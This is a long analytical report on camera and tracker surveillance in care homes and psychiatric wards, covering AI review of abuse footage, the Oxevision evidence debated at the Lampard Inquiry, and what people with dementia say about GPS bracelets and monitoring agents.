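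The researchers also worried about carers' sense of duty. Good carers see themselves as trusted to act for the resident's benefit, and a camera may lead them to act for the viewer instead. They might hurry a reluctant resident through a wash because the procedure calls for one, or avoid a hug that could look wrong on film. Defenders of cameras can answer that many professions accept checks on their work, and that trust at Muckamore mostly protected the abusers. Footage can also clear a carer of a false accusation. Even if these points are right, cameras may still weaken carers' sense of duty, particularly in a home where nobody had given cause for suspicion.

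Finally, facilities may extend the use of cameras from detecting abuse to monitoring staff and residents generally. Care Protect's daily checks already cover infection control, the use of protective equipment and help at mealtimes. Such function creep can benefit residents, for instance by improving hand-washing, but a carer who accepted cameras as a protection against cruelty may not have agreed to have her use of gloves checked. Rules restricting the use of footage are the usual safeguard proposed, but they work only if someone other than the home's management can enforce them.

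### Would AI review change the balance?

The cameras at Muckamore recorded 300,000 hours of footage, which would take one person working 1,600 hours a year about 190 years to watch at normal speed. Software that picked out the most suspicious 1% would leave 3,000 hours, or less than two years' work for one person. It could also pick out footage within days of an incident.

False alerts matter less in this kind of search than in fall detection, because a reviewer can dismiss a harmless clip in seconds and staff don't have to stop washing a resident to check it. Missed abuse matters more, because once software has set aside 99% of the footage, people are unlikely to look at it.

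Some kinds of mistreatment should be fairly easy for software to find. The reviewer who spoke to BBC News described a patient whom staff left crying in a seclusion room for 40 minutes. Software that recognises a person alone behind a closed door can time how long he stays there. Force is harder to judge, because the same grip may be an assault or may stop a patient from hurting someone, and the difference may depend on a care plan or on what happened before the clip began.

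The closest test of abuse-detection software in care is the South Australian pilot, whose software looked for both violence and falls and missed most real events. Software has improved since 2022, so the pilot's error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But better results on other kinds of video would not show that these systems can recognise abuse on a dementia unit. A fair test would run the software on footage that trained reviewers had already watched in full and count what it missed.

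Research on CCTV and crime in general gives some reason for optimism. The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal summarises a review in which actively monitored cameras prevented more crime than passive ones, and AI could make active monitoring affordable for homes that cannot pay people to watch. Carers might fear software more than a human viewer if it reliably detected abuse, or learn to ignore it if it flagged everyone.

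The best use for AI at present is probably to search existing footage after an allegation or an unexplained injury, with a trained reviewer from outside the home checking the results. This could have helped at Muckamore without any new cameras. Scanning every bedroom around the clock is much harder to justify on this evidence. Staff and residents have so far been protected from general surveillance because nobody has time to watch everything, and constant scanning would remove that protection. A home that can search its recordings for signs of violence can also use them to monitor staff, for example by checking how often carers sit down.

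## Bedroom cameras on psychiatric wards: the Oxevision evidence

Oxevision is probably the best-documented case of continuous monitoring of people who may be unable to leave. It puts cameras in the bedrooms of psychiatric patients, who may be detained by law and have nowhere else on the ward to be alone. Researchers have written dozens of papers about it. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths under mental health services in Essex, has also heard about it from the company that makes it, hospital trusts, campaigners and bereaved families.

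### What the system does

The device is a white box near the ceiling in a corner of the room, with infrared sensors and a camera, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. Its software reads pulse and breathing, follows the patient's movements, and alerts staff to signs of distress or unusual activity.

CQC's guide describes staff viewing patients in 15-second clips, but Williamson (2026), in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, reports that the camera films around the clock and that staff can open unblurred live video on handheld and wall-mounted screens at any time. Limiting each view to 15 seconds would not stop someone from looking again a minute later.

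Oxevision's maker, formerly Oxehealth, is now called LIO. Half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used the system, according to data given to the inquiry. *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms* (Weaver, 2026) put the share at 40%.

The best argument for the camera is that the checks staff make without it are intermittent and can disturb patients. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, a study from a high-secure hospital, explains that staff there mostly observe patients through a window in the door every 15 to 30 minutes, so they can miss a decline in between. Taking vital signs in person can keep patients awake, so a patient whom staff would otherwise wake several times a night has a good reason to want a camera. The researchers also cite evidence linking these checks to agitation,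 aggression and suicidal behaviour.

### Where the 44% comes from

CQC commissioned the consultancy SQW to review the evidence on vision-based monitoring systems. SQW drew on 68 documents and 11 interviews and reported in March 2024. CQC's summary, *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), reports that self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% on wards with cameras relative to other wards, and that one dangerous form of it fell by 48%. Both figures come from one study, which supplied most of the evidence on self-harm. Some patients' accounts suggested that the technology could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it took.

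Ndebele and colleagues published the study in 2024, and Oxehealth employees were involved in it. One women's ward and one men's ward at a trust in Coventry and Warwickshire got the cameras. The researchers compared incident reports from before and after the change with reports from control wards without cameras. They did not assign the wards at random.

The statisticians Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou of the University of Oxford reviewed 45 papers on Oxevision for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), and took the result apart when they gave evidence in July. On the wards with cameras, self-harm fell by 22%. That was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval included an increase. Meanwhile self-harm rose on the control wards. The 44% comes from dividing one change by the other:

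(1 − 0.22) ÷ (1 + rise on control wards) = 1 − 0.44.

For this to hold, self-harm on the control wards must have gone up by about 39%.

Using control wards is good practice, and if a shared cause was increasing self-harm everywhere, a 22% fall on a ward with cameras was a good result. But nobody has explained the rise on the control wards, and with so few wards, a handful of patients could account for it. Chua and colleagues argued in a commentary that comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another exaggerates the benefit, and Christodoulou told the inquiry that this criticism was fair. A manager who reads "44%" will probably think that self-harm nearly halved where the cameras were, when it fell by 22%.

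The study also counted only what happened in bedrooms, so it would have missed any self-harm that moved elsewhere on the ward.

### The other studies and who paid for them

Nobody has run a randomised trial of Oxevision on psychiatric wards. Most of the results the statisticians discussed come from small comparisons or from models, and the company was involved in nearly all of them.

| Result | Basis | The company's part |
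|---|---|---|
| 44% less self-harm in bedrooms, relative to control wards | Two wards with cameras and some control wards | Employees involved |
| Fewer assaults, and less use of fast-acting sedation after them | One men's intensive care ward, 12 months before and after | Employed two authors and helped to compile and analyse the data |
| Fewer falls at night | Two dementia wards, 12 months before and 22 months after | Not discussed at the hearing |
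| Fewer safety incidents of several kinds | Pooled results from six trusts | Employed some authors of an earlier version |
| Savings of about £72,000 per ward per year | Economic model of intensive care wards | Funded the model and the paper |

Donnelly pointed out that many good studies involve companies. What matters is how the researchers guard against bias, for example by publishing their analysis plan before they see the data, or by having someone analyse the results without knowing which group had the cameras.

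Kekic and colleagues published a first version of the pooled study in 2023, but the journal retracted it because they had not declared in the conflicts of interest section that some of them worked for Oxehealth. Those authors had named their employer elsewhere in the paper, but the journal hides authors' names and affiliations from its reviewers, so the reviewers did not know. Kekic disagreed with the retraction.

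The 2026 version, with data from six trusts, reports "a promising association" between the system and fewer safety incidents, and calls for better-controlled studies. Pooling helps with small samples but cannot correct a bias that the underlying studies share. The researchers also assumed, without formally testing it, that the cameras had much the same effect at every trust. The campaign group Stop Oxevision argues in a paper on its website that the analysis shows no statistically significant association for four of the five safety measures.

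SQW also found that one trust had reported a 26% fall in the use of restraint across four psychiatric intensive care units, which look after the most acutely ill patients. The figure is the trust's own, and other changes on the units could explain the fall. Some of the people SQW heard from considered the camera itself a restrictive practice. If they are right, a ward that replaces some restraint with constant filming has not necessarily become less restrictive.

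The economic studies show most clearly what hospitals hoped to gain. In two papers by Malcolm and colleagues, much of the saving came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with a patient continuously. The model for acute adult wards assumed 20% fewer of these hours, but the data were compatible with anything from a 36% fall to a 13% rise. For intensive care wards, the assumed fall was 7%, but the data were compatible with a 41% rise. When the researchers left one-to-one observation out of the calculation, the saving on an intensive care ward fell from about £72,000 a year to £1,140.

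Two more economic studies are weaker still. On 15 July 2026, eight days before the statisticians gave evidence, a journal retracted the one by Buckley and colleagues because its inputs were poorly justified and its choice of data may have been biased. All the authors agreed. None of them worked for the company, but it had helped decide to publish the paper. In the other study, by the York Health Economics Consortium, Oxehealth analysed the data and the economists never saw the data themselves.

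These models fit badly with the usual description of Oxevision as adding to care without replacing staff. If the cameras pay for themselves mainly by saving staff time, a trust has a financial reason to let them replace people. It also has a reason to want patients to agree to them, because, as the statisticians confirmed, the expected savings shrink when patients refuse. A patient might still be glad of fewer one-to-one hours, since having someone beside her all day is intrusive too.

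Independent reviewers have reached similar conclusions. In *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance on mental health wards. They judged the studies too different to combine and found insufficient evidence that the technology improved safety or cut costs. Donnelly and Christodoulou wrote that the evidence gives "only limited and cautious support" to Oxevision, though they did not find that it fails. After years of use in a large share of England's trusts, there is still no good estimate of its effect on patient safety.

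### Consent and two deaths

Much of the argument about consent is over whether a patient's silence counts as agreement. Under implied consent, staff tell a patient about the camera and treat her as having agreed unless she objects. But a newly arrived patient may be frightened, sedated or convinced that people are spying on her, so her silence is poor evidence that she agrees.

Sophie Alderman was 27 when she died by suicide at Rochford hospital in Essex in August 2022. Her illness had made her afraid of being spied on. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says there is no clear record that Sophie understood the camera in her bedroom or consented to it. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports Smith's evidence that the monitoring was unsafe and contributed to Sophie's paranoia. Smith also says the system's alerts failed to protect her daughter.

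Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in 2021. According to Nina Ali, a lawyer whose firm represents the family, staff muted alerts and left Elise alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive in her room. Other witnesses also described staff muting alerts or turning down the volume, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, which relays a Guardian report. Alert fatigue is one possible reason, though the accounts do not include how many false alerts those staff had been getting.

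If Ali's account is right, better software would not have helped Elise, because staff had silenced the system. In Sophie's case, the camera may have done harm before there was any alert for staff to answer. When a patient's illness makes her believe that she is being watched, doctors can usually tell her that she isn't, but they cannot honestly say so on a ward with a camera in the bedroom.

Other patients have reacted in similar ways. Stop Oxevision's Hat Porter and a co-author criticised the high-secure hospital study, in which researchers interviewed staff and patients. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues replied in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”* (2026) that they had reported patients' paranoia and anxiety, and that staff and patients who knew the system had helped design the study and interpret the results. SQW also noted that cameras could make symptoms worse.

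The inquiry also heard that five patients whom Oxevision was monitoring at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. Judging whether the cameras made deaths more or less likely would also require knowing how many patients the system monitored, how ill they were, and how many similar patients died on wards without it.

### The company's reply

Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, said in evidence in October 2025 that the system had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. She counted 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond when patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. She also said it freed staff from paperwork.

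If even a small share of those 1,774 incidents were rescues, the cameras have spared many people serious injury, and that should not be dismissed because a company reported it. But the count has the same weakness as the five deaths. It does not show how often staff would have reached the patient in time anyway, on their next round or because they heard a noise. It also leaves out the times when staff trusted the system and it missed something. The lack of a trial matters because comparing wards with and without cameras could account for all of this.

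Cozens accepted that the system may not suit everyone. When counsel asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes". According to NSUN, a mental health network led by service users, the Essex trust told the inquiry that Oxevision might be open to misuse at every trust that has it, including its own.

### One camera under four sets of rules

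The Lampard Inquiry asked other trusts how they used Oxevision. *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) describes four trusts whose rules differ so much that patients would experience the system very differently.

Oxford Health has put Oxevision in 25 of its 26 mental health wards. It has always kept the camera off until the patient agrees, although clinicians can override a refusal if she lacks capacity and they think monitoring is in her best interests. Feedback from staff and patients was generally positive, but the trust twice had to suspend testing, and an internal report after the pilot said the supplier should have been more open from the start.

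At first, North East London NHS Foundation Trust's procedure required staff to tell patients about the system but not to get their consent. If a patient objected, the clinical team would respect their wishes "if clinically safe to do so". By October 2023 the procedure required opt-in consent for bedrooms. The trust reviewed the system in July 2025 and found little evidence that patients' consent had been fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The reviewers recommended ending its use in all bedrooms, and the trust has now stopped using it on most wards.

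That review gives reason to doubt that an opt-in rule is enough to ensure that patients consent freely. The person asking for consent works for the ward that decides when the patient can go out and go home, so the patient may well think that refusing will count against her, whatever the policy says.

East London NHS Foundation Trust uses Oxevision only in seclusion rooms. It does not always seek consent, and a patient cannot opt out unless clinicians agree. South London and Maudsley used it in one seclusion room without seeking consent and, under a best-interests decision, on a unit built for a single patient. It no longer uses the system, because the patient's placement ended and the seclusion room closed. North East London has kept its cameras on by default in seclusion rooms and in the suites for people detained in a crisis under section 136 of the Mental Health Act.

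The patients with the least freedom also tend to have the least say over the camera, yet the camera may be easiest to defend in seclusion. A secluded patient may have just had a sedative, so staff need to know that she is breathing, and checking in person may mean several people entering the room and holding her. East London NHS Foundation Trust says the system supports a less restrictive way of doing basic observations. In an ordinary bedroom, a nurse can usually knock, so the camera replaces a much milder intrusion.

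### From one complaint to the October hearings

In March 2026 a patient known as Miss B won a complaint about the Essex trust's use of Oxevision in her care. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints the NHS has not resolved, told the trust to compensate her and change its policy, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). A 2025 review for the trust had found only "limited assurance" about consent.

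The trust then carried out a rapid review, which set out the options of pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. It kept the system but made it opt-in, so the camera stays off until a patient gives informed consent. One patient's complaint did more to bring about this change in Essex than any of the research had. The trust also commissioned a wider review.

In June the Guardian reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, had opened an inquiry into Oxevision. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have asked the office to examine whether the system collects, processes and keeps patients' data lawfully. Oxevision's maker told Novara Media that it works with its partners to ensure rigorous compliance and that patient safety is its absolute priority (*‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, 2026).

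In December 2025, campaigners and families asked the public inquiry for an interim recommendation to stop using Oxevision in bedrooms. Baroness Lampard said she wanted more evidence first. After three weeks of hearings in July, the inquiry announced that it would devote its next hearing to possible interim recommendations on two matters, one of them observation and technology (*October 2026 Hearing* (2026)). As that hearing opened, Lampard said she would make recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients, and that the evidence would be relevant across the country (Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026)).

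On 20 October Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 bereaved families, asked the chair to recommend suspending the system. He argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visiting patients. Brenda Campbell, for other families, wanted the system removed from bedrooms and wards altogether. The next day, Stop Oxevision was still calling for interim recommendations in *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026). The chair does not appear to have announced any by early December.

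According to the same article, regulators spent years passing responsibility to one another. It says that NHS England referred ten trusts to CQC only after Stop Oxevision, whose members include former patients, had reviewed trusts' practices without pay. NHS England and CQC have issued guidance on these systems, but the timing of those referrals suggests that they learned about some of the worst practice from patients.

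### What an inquiry can establish, and what needs a study

An inquiry can find out what happened to one person. It can ask whether an alert sounded, who muted it, what staff recorded about consent, and what managers knew at the time. It can also obtain documents that researchers seldom see, such as North East London's critical review and Oxford's complaints about its supplier. Institutions may change their practices before they have to answer questions. According to the BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*, the Essex trust disclosed "very substantial changes" to its use of Oxevision less than three working days before a hearing on the subject.

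But this inquiry examines deaths, and families whose relatives survived because of an alert have no reason to appear before it. It therefore cannot determine whether a typical patient is safer with a camera, however many cases it hears. A study that compares enough similar wards can estimate that, although deaths are so rare that researchers would probably have to count self-harm or falls instead. That comparison would not show whether Sophie Alderman understood what was on her wall. For most of the Oxevision papers, researchers did not ask patients or staff about their experiences.

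The two can also support each other. Anyone who read the paper closely could have found the 22% figure from 2024 onwards, but families and trusts learned where the 44% had come from only when counsel questioned two statisticians in public. A trial is also possible. It could randomise consenting patients or particular rooms, as Donnelly suggested, or whole wards.

Nobody has to follow the inquiry's recommendations or respond to them formally, according to Ireton's briefing for the inquiry. *Reforming the UK Public Inquiry Process* (Ireton, 2025) describes public inquiries as advisory and part of the political system, not a legal process.

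### How far this carries over to care homes

Little of the evidence on effectiveness applies to care homes, because most of it concerns self-harm, assaults and restraint among acutely ill adults. Christodoulou urged great caution even in applying results from one type of psychiatric ward to another.

Falls are the exception. Wright and Singh's study of two dementia wards, in the same trust as the self-harm study, found fewer falls at night and fewer visits to A&E. Its patients resemble care home residents more closely than any others in this research. However, the researchers counted only night-time falls in bedrooms, studied a single hospital and had no control group. Hours of enhanced observation fell by 71%, but they did not analyse this further because the policy on observations had changed partway through the study. The results justify a trial in care homes, but not yet buying the system.

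The problems with consent and alerts are likely to carry over to care homes more readily. A resident may depend just as much as a patient on the people who ask for her consent, and a night carer can mute a phone as easily as a nurse can. Some problems may be worse in care homes, because a psychiatric patient usually goes home after weeks or months and may recover enough to say what the camera was like, whereas a resident with dementia may live with one for the rest of her life.

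Much of what the public knows about Oxevision comes from former patients who requested documents, wrote papers and gave evidence. People with advanced dementia cannot do this for themselves, so similar failings in care homes could last much longer before anyone outside hears about them.

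## What residents and people with dementia say about being monitored and tracked

Much of what researchers publish about the views of care home residents with dementia comes from somebody else.

*Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of nursing homes from 14 countries. Twenty of the studies included residents' views, but 17 of those relied wholly or partly on other people to report them. Nurses did this most often, and in two studies the technology's developers did. People with dementia were also a minority in *People with dementia and carers online discussing surveillance*, which analysed 120 posts on a Dutch dementia forum by 38 family carers and seven people with dementia.

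People who answer on residents' behalf can misjudge them. The review cites research in which nursing staff tended to overestimate residents' well-being. People who speak for residents also have their own priorities. Nurses rated residents' safety above their experience of freedom, while academics tended to do the opposite. Nurses asked what residents want will therefore probably emphasize safety concerns such as falls.

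Several of the residents who spoke for themselves knew they depended on care and accepted the technology as part of receiving it. They felt safer when staff knew where they were and came when an alarm sounded. Coded doors gave them some privacy by stopping other residents from wandering into their rooms. But they feared devices would replace time with staff, and they wanted the place to keep feeling like a home. Cameras worried them more than other devices did, especially the thought of being recognisable while they washed.

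The reviewers sorted these views using a psychological theory of 19 basic values and classed residents' acceptance of their situation as "humility". Some of this acceptance may be resignation. A resident who calls a sensor part of the deal may not approve of it, and may not have been offered an alternative.

### Bracelets in two Dutch facilities

Researchers can learn some of what residents think about monitoring by watching what they do, because a person who cannot answer questions about a bracelet can still take it off. *The experiences of people with dementia and intellectual disabilities with surveillance technologies* (Niemeijer, Depla and colleagues, 2015) draws on fieldwork in a dementia nursing home and a residence for people with intellectual disabilities. Some residents wore electronic bracelets that opened doors that stayed shut for others.

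In a set of conference slides titled *Safety first?*, Niemeijer (2020) quotes from 2010 field notes. One resident, Mr J., had found a quiet spot with a view, away from the other residents. A nursing assistant was happy for him, because he used to retreat to his bedroom and "sit there all day". Others got lost and ended up in the reception area, a utility room, a neighbouring unit or outside the building.

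The opening doors also affected residents who were not allowed through them, and who often tried to slip through behind someone else. After staff brought one of them, Mrs van G., back to her seat, she said she had wanted to go where the man went, and complained, "They always take things from you that you want to do." If the door were locked for everybody, she would at least not see other people being allowed to leave several times a day. Comparisons between tracking and locked doors usually leave out residents like her.

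Some residents objected to the technology itself. Mr L. thought the bracelets gave people freedom but didn't want one, because then everybody would know that he belonged to something, "like a patient". Others missed the company of staff or disliked being watched.

If surveillance works as Foucault described, residents who know they are being watched should restrict what they do. The field notes give little support for this, since several residents with bracelets went further than before, and Mr L. was more worried about how he would look. But many residents may not have understood that the bracelet had anything to do with the doors. Niemeijer and colleagues conclude that the devices presuppose an ideal user quite unlike the vulnerable people who wear them. Such a user would know why the door had opened and how to get back.

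Foley, an editor at the American Journal of Nursing, summarises a companion paper on the same two facilities, which found that staff often preferred to keep residents close by, and behind locked doors at night, even though the bracelets allowed staff to track them. Staff also sometimes forgot to remove a bracelet once the original reason for it had passed, so a resident could be both tracked and locked in, perhaps without currently needing either.

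The fieldwork covered only two facilities, and a researcher chose the extracts in the slides. This evidence can show that these reactions happen, but not how common they are.

### Sensors in place of restraint

Care providers often see surveillance as an "intermediate measure" to try before physically restraining someone, according to the systematic review *Factors Affecting the Implementation, Use, and Adoption of Real-Time Location System Technology*. If sensors do replace belts and fixed table tops, residents should be better off.

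*Quality of life of nursing-home residents with dementia subject to surveillance technology* (te Boekhorst, Depla and colleagues, 2012) compared 170 residents of six Dutch nursing homes who had surveillance technology with 22 whom staff physically restrained. The study measured five aspects of quality of life on three occasions using QUALIDEM, a questionnaire that carers fill in from observation, so it did not ask the residents themselves.

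Of the 22 restrained residents, 18 needed a great deal of help with everyday activities. To make the two groups more comparable, the researchers analysed only the 53 most dependent residents across both. Those with surveillance technology showed more positive emotion, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and stage of dementia.

The study had so few restrained residents that it could have detected only a large difference, so it does not show that restraint is harmless. It also left out the residents with most to gain, those who can stand up without help and so could make use of an open door. Still, the result is evidence against a claim suppliers might like to make, that putting a sensor in the room is enough to make a very dependent resident happier.

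Evidence about freedom of movement in general is more encouraging. *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents*, an exploratory study that followed Dutch residents over time, found that more freedom was associated with better health. This may be partly because homes give more freedom to residents who are already healthier. A related study, *Freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents with dementia*, cites a review that found locked doors were a common and significant source of frustration for residents.

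### How a tracker opens a door or becomes a fence

A GPS tracker works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile network. Walls block the satellite signals, so some care homes use real-time location systems indoors instead. *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care* (Liougas and Grigorovich, 2026) describes these as tags, badges or bracelets that communicate with sensors throughout the building. The simplest systems only monitor the exits. *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility*, a review of how care homes control residents' movements, found transmitters in bracelets, or sewn into clothes, that set off an alarm at the door. A resident can take off a bracelet, but she can't object to a tag in her clothes if she doesn't know it is there.

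As with the retired baker's walk, a tracker's effect depends on what the home allowed before. In a closed nursing home, residents can move around their own unit but cannot leave it alone. In a semi-open one, they can use the whole building and its enclosed garden, and in an open one, they can go wherever they want. A tracker gives a resident of a closed home more freedom if staff let her go where she wants because she wears it. It becomes a digital fence if staff fetch her back whenever she crosses a line on a map.

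GPS trackers have given residents more freedom to go out in some places. *Social Innovation Toward a Meaningful Everyday Life for Nursing Home Residents* describes Norwegian nursing homes with few fences, where restless residents who found walking calming could take long walks with a tracker instead of a carer. Staff discussed the tracking with residents, relatives and doctors before introducing it. Many residents enjoyed the walks, which gave meaning to their lives. But these homes already wanted people to go out, and a home that buys the same trackers because it fears residents will go missing may use them differently.

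The largest GPS study described here, also from Norway, is *Persons with Dementia and Their Caregivers Using GPS* (Øderud, Landmark and colleagues, 2015). It followed 208 people with dementia or similar difficulties in 19 municipalities. Their average age was 77, and 70% lived in their own homes. People with early dementia took part in interviews, while relatives or staff spoke for those with more severe dementia.

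Most participants valued being able to keep walking alone, and most did not feel monitored. One said, "Now, safety is more important than privacy". Without the tracker, some relatives would have stopped the person from going out alone, so for those families it prevented a restriction. Relatives also described some restraint in using it. One felt "like an intruder" when looking up the person's location without a reason.

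The wearers had little control over the device. Professionals charged it and switched it on for about half of them, and relatives did so for 30%. About 4% of wearers did this alone, and another 4% shared the task with a relative. Professionals were also slightly more likely than relatives to be able to look up the wearer's location.

Satisfaction was high partly because of who took part. The few people who refused a tracker did not get one, and participants had to be able to cope with traffic. The researchers also counted acceptance shown through body language, which may mean only that people did not push the device away.

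Several things that a family would want to know are missing:

- *Outings.* Norwegian SciTech News' *Documenting how dementia sufferers benefit from GPS* reports that almost all users did more physical activity. The paper itself does not count outings before and after people got the tracker.
- *Time to being found.* Øderud and colleagues give no figures for how long people were missing, with or without GPS. A comparison would be difficult, since nobody knows exactly when a person without a tracker lost her way.
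- *Distress.* The study did not measure it. Relatives said they were less anxious, and the wearers mostly spoke of freedom and safety.

The study had no comparison group, so some participants might have kept up their walks without GPS. About half of all participants stopped using GPS during the three-year project, most often because they could no longer go out. A tracker can extend the period in which someone walks alone, but this study doesn't show by how much.

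### One tracker under two sets of rules

One man in the Norwegian study walked alone every day with his GPS tracker until he went into a nursing home for rehabilitation. Staff there had no training in using the tracker and did not let him walk outside alone. When he got home, he said "I have been to prison" and that he would never go back.

His tracker worked equally well in both places, but nobody in the nursing home used it. Below are two invented sets of rules that the home might have written for his walks if it had trained its staff. Either would work with the tracker he already had.

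| | Rules that enlarge his freedom | Rules that shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Where he can go | Anywhere he can walk safely | The grounds of the home |
| Who looks at the map | The carer on duty, if he is 30 minutes late | Any carer or relative, at any time |
| What happens next | Someone goes to meet him if he seems lost | Someone brings him back |
| What happens to the record | Staff delete it when he returns | Staff keep it for his next care review |

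One afternoon he walks to a café, normally an hour's round trip, and stays to talk to a friend. Under the first set of rules, the carer looks at the map when he is half an hour late, sees that he is at the café and leaves him alone. Under the second, she gets an alert two minutes after he sets out and brings him back from the gate. If he tries again the next day, the record will show two "escapes" in a week, and the manager may decide that he should not go into the grounds alone either.

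The first set is riskier. If he falls ten minutes into his walk, nobody will look at the map for another 80 minutes. He and his wife might accept that risk for the sake of his walks, while a man who has frequent seizures might want someone to look much sooner. They could shorten the delay without letting anybody follow him on a map all day.

Even the strict rules would have been better than the nursing home's, which did not let him go out alone at all. But he could no longer have gone to the café as he had before, and the home could still have told his family that the tracker gave him freedom.

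### What people with dementia in Germany thought

Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, asking them about fictional cases illustrated with comic strips. One case involved two versions of a GPS bracelet. The first constantly sent the wearer's location to the carer, and the second sent a signal only when the wearer left a set area.

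Both groups liked the bracelet overall, but many people vehemently rejected permanent tracking. Mr Schwarz, who has dementia, imagined a man whose family had told him not to go to the lake. If the man kept going, his family would know from the tracker, and he would "certainly be reproached afterwards". Mr Schwarz expected the tracker to cause arguments at home even if nobody stopped the man from going.

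Some people with dementia would accept more risk in return for privacy or independence. Others did not want the independence that the bracelet offered, because they were afraid of accidents or getting lost and would rather rely on other people. Many relatives were willing to limit the person's privacy and independence to keep them safe. A relative who decides on someone's behalf may therefore favour tracking more than that person would have, although a frightened person might choose more supervision than the relative expects.

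The interviewees were much more critical of emotion recognition. In the fictional case, a camera watches a person with dementia for early signs of anger or other negative feelings. When it detects them, it alerts the carer and suggests what to do, without sending pictures or sound. Most interviewees still saw it as an invasion of privacy. Mr Schwarz said a camera tracking you makes you think "I'd rather go somewhere else".

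People with dementia also wanted to be able to express bad moods, and several relatives agreed that they had a right to do so if they did not endanger anyone. Ms Schneider, a family carer, thought it would be terrible if somebody came to calm a person down at the first sign of every emotion, and said you might as well drug them. Ms Lehmann, whose husband has dementia, disagreed. An aggressive argument affects her long after it ends, and she saw no reason to go through one if a device could warn her.

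Ms Lehmann's reason is good, and a warning might also spare her husband some misery. But anger is one of the last ways a person with severe dementia can complain. If a resident gets angry whenever a certain carer washes her, software that prompts staff to soothe her could hide a problem they ought to investigate. The same alert could help her if it led someone to ask what had happened just before. Löbe and Petersen's interviewees were responding to a drawing and a short description, so they could not say which would happen in practice.

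Ten of the 12 people with dementia were at an early stage. Many did not want any of the technologies for themselves at present, but could imagine using them if their dementia got worse, or thought they might suit others with severe symptoms.

### Control now, an advocate later

An American study found a similar difference between people who felt well and people who had begun to notice a decline. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of AI agents to 16 older people who considered themselves healthy and to nine who said they had memory problems, each with a family carer. In the storyboards, one agent told a woman's son about her driving mistakes, and another locked the front door when a man with memory loss tried to leave.

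The healthy participants wanted to control the agent and have it work quietly in the background. Those with memory problems wanted it to take a more active part. Several thought it should tell their family when they made mistakes, and they hoped that an agent that had learned about them over many years could speak up for them once they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman suggested naming the agent in her legal papers, alongside her end-of-life wishes.

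Participants wanted the agent to be an advocate as well as a carer, which might mean disagreeing with the family. They suspected that relatives sometimes act against an older person's wishes, and they expected an agent to be able to say so without damaging the relationship. They also worried that it might "rat you out" to your children. Family carers mostly wanted the final say. An agent meant to serve both the older person and the carer would have to take sides, and Chang and colleagues note that researchers know little about how people react to the question of whom an agent works for.

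The study compared two small groups rather than following people from health into decline. The groups were not clearly distinct, since seven of the 16 "healthy" participants also said they had memory problems, while only one person in the other group had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. None of the participants had lived with such an agent. People plausibly want more help as they decline, but a person with advanced dementia might find a talking machine that locks the door frightening, whatever she said about the storyboard years earlier.

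### How capacity, gratitude and dependence affect the answers

Interviews favour people who can still explain themselves. *From the Perspective of People with Dementia* used several creative methods to ask residents about freedom and safety, and found that the method most like a structured interview suited them badly. Residents who could still speak logically wanted to make their own decisions and go outside alone, and those who felt they lacked freedom or safety were mostly in this group. For residents who spoke little or illogically, the researchers relied mostly on observation, which suggested that warmth and connection with other people mattered to them.

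Going out may matter less to people as dementia advances, or observers may miss a resident's wish to be somewhere else because it is harder to see than her enjoyment of company. Until researchers can distinguish between these explanations, a quiet resident's apparent contentment is a poor reason to lock the door.

Gratitude can make people sound keener on monitoring than they are. Some Norwegian participants did not think they needed GPS but carried it in case their relatives wanted to find them. That is a good reason to carry a tracker, and nobody should overrule it, but it means a high acceptance rate may partly reflect how much people care about their families. Several of the healthy Americans likewise feared becoming a burden.

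A resident may also depend on someone who is listening to the interview. Hospital and nursing-home staff helped to recruit the German interviewees, and a relative or carer sat in on three of the 12 interviews with people with dementia. In the American study, every person with memory problems took part alongside their carer. One man said that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know". He may well have meant it, but saying the opposite would have been awkward with his carer beside him.

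Small changes in wording also affect how people respond to technology. When Chang and colleagues tested their storyboards, people with memory impairment tended to dislike technology described as "AI" or an "agent", but were more open to the same scenarios when the researchers called it a "bot". A survey showing that most residents accept sensors therefore needs to include the wording used to describe them.

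Some of these influences can make monitoring look worse than it is. A resident may complain about a bracelet because she is angry about living in a care home at all, or refuse a tracker because accepting it would mean admitting that she gets lost. Discounting grateful answers while taking every complaint at face value would therefore be unfair. Researchers can judge both better by talking to people alone, talking to them again after they have used the device for a while, and comparing what they say with whether they keep it on.

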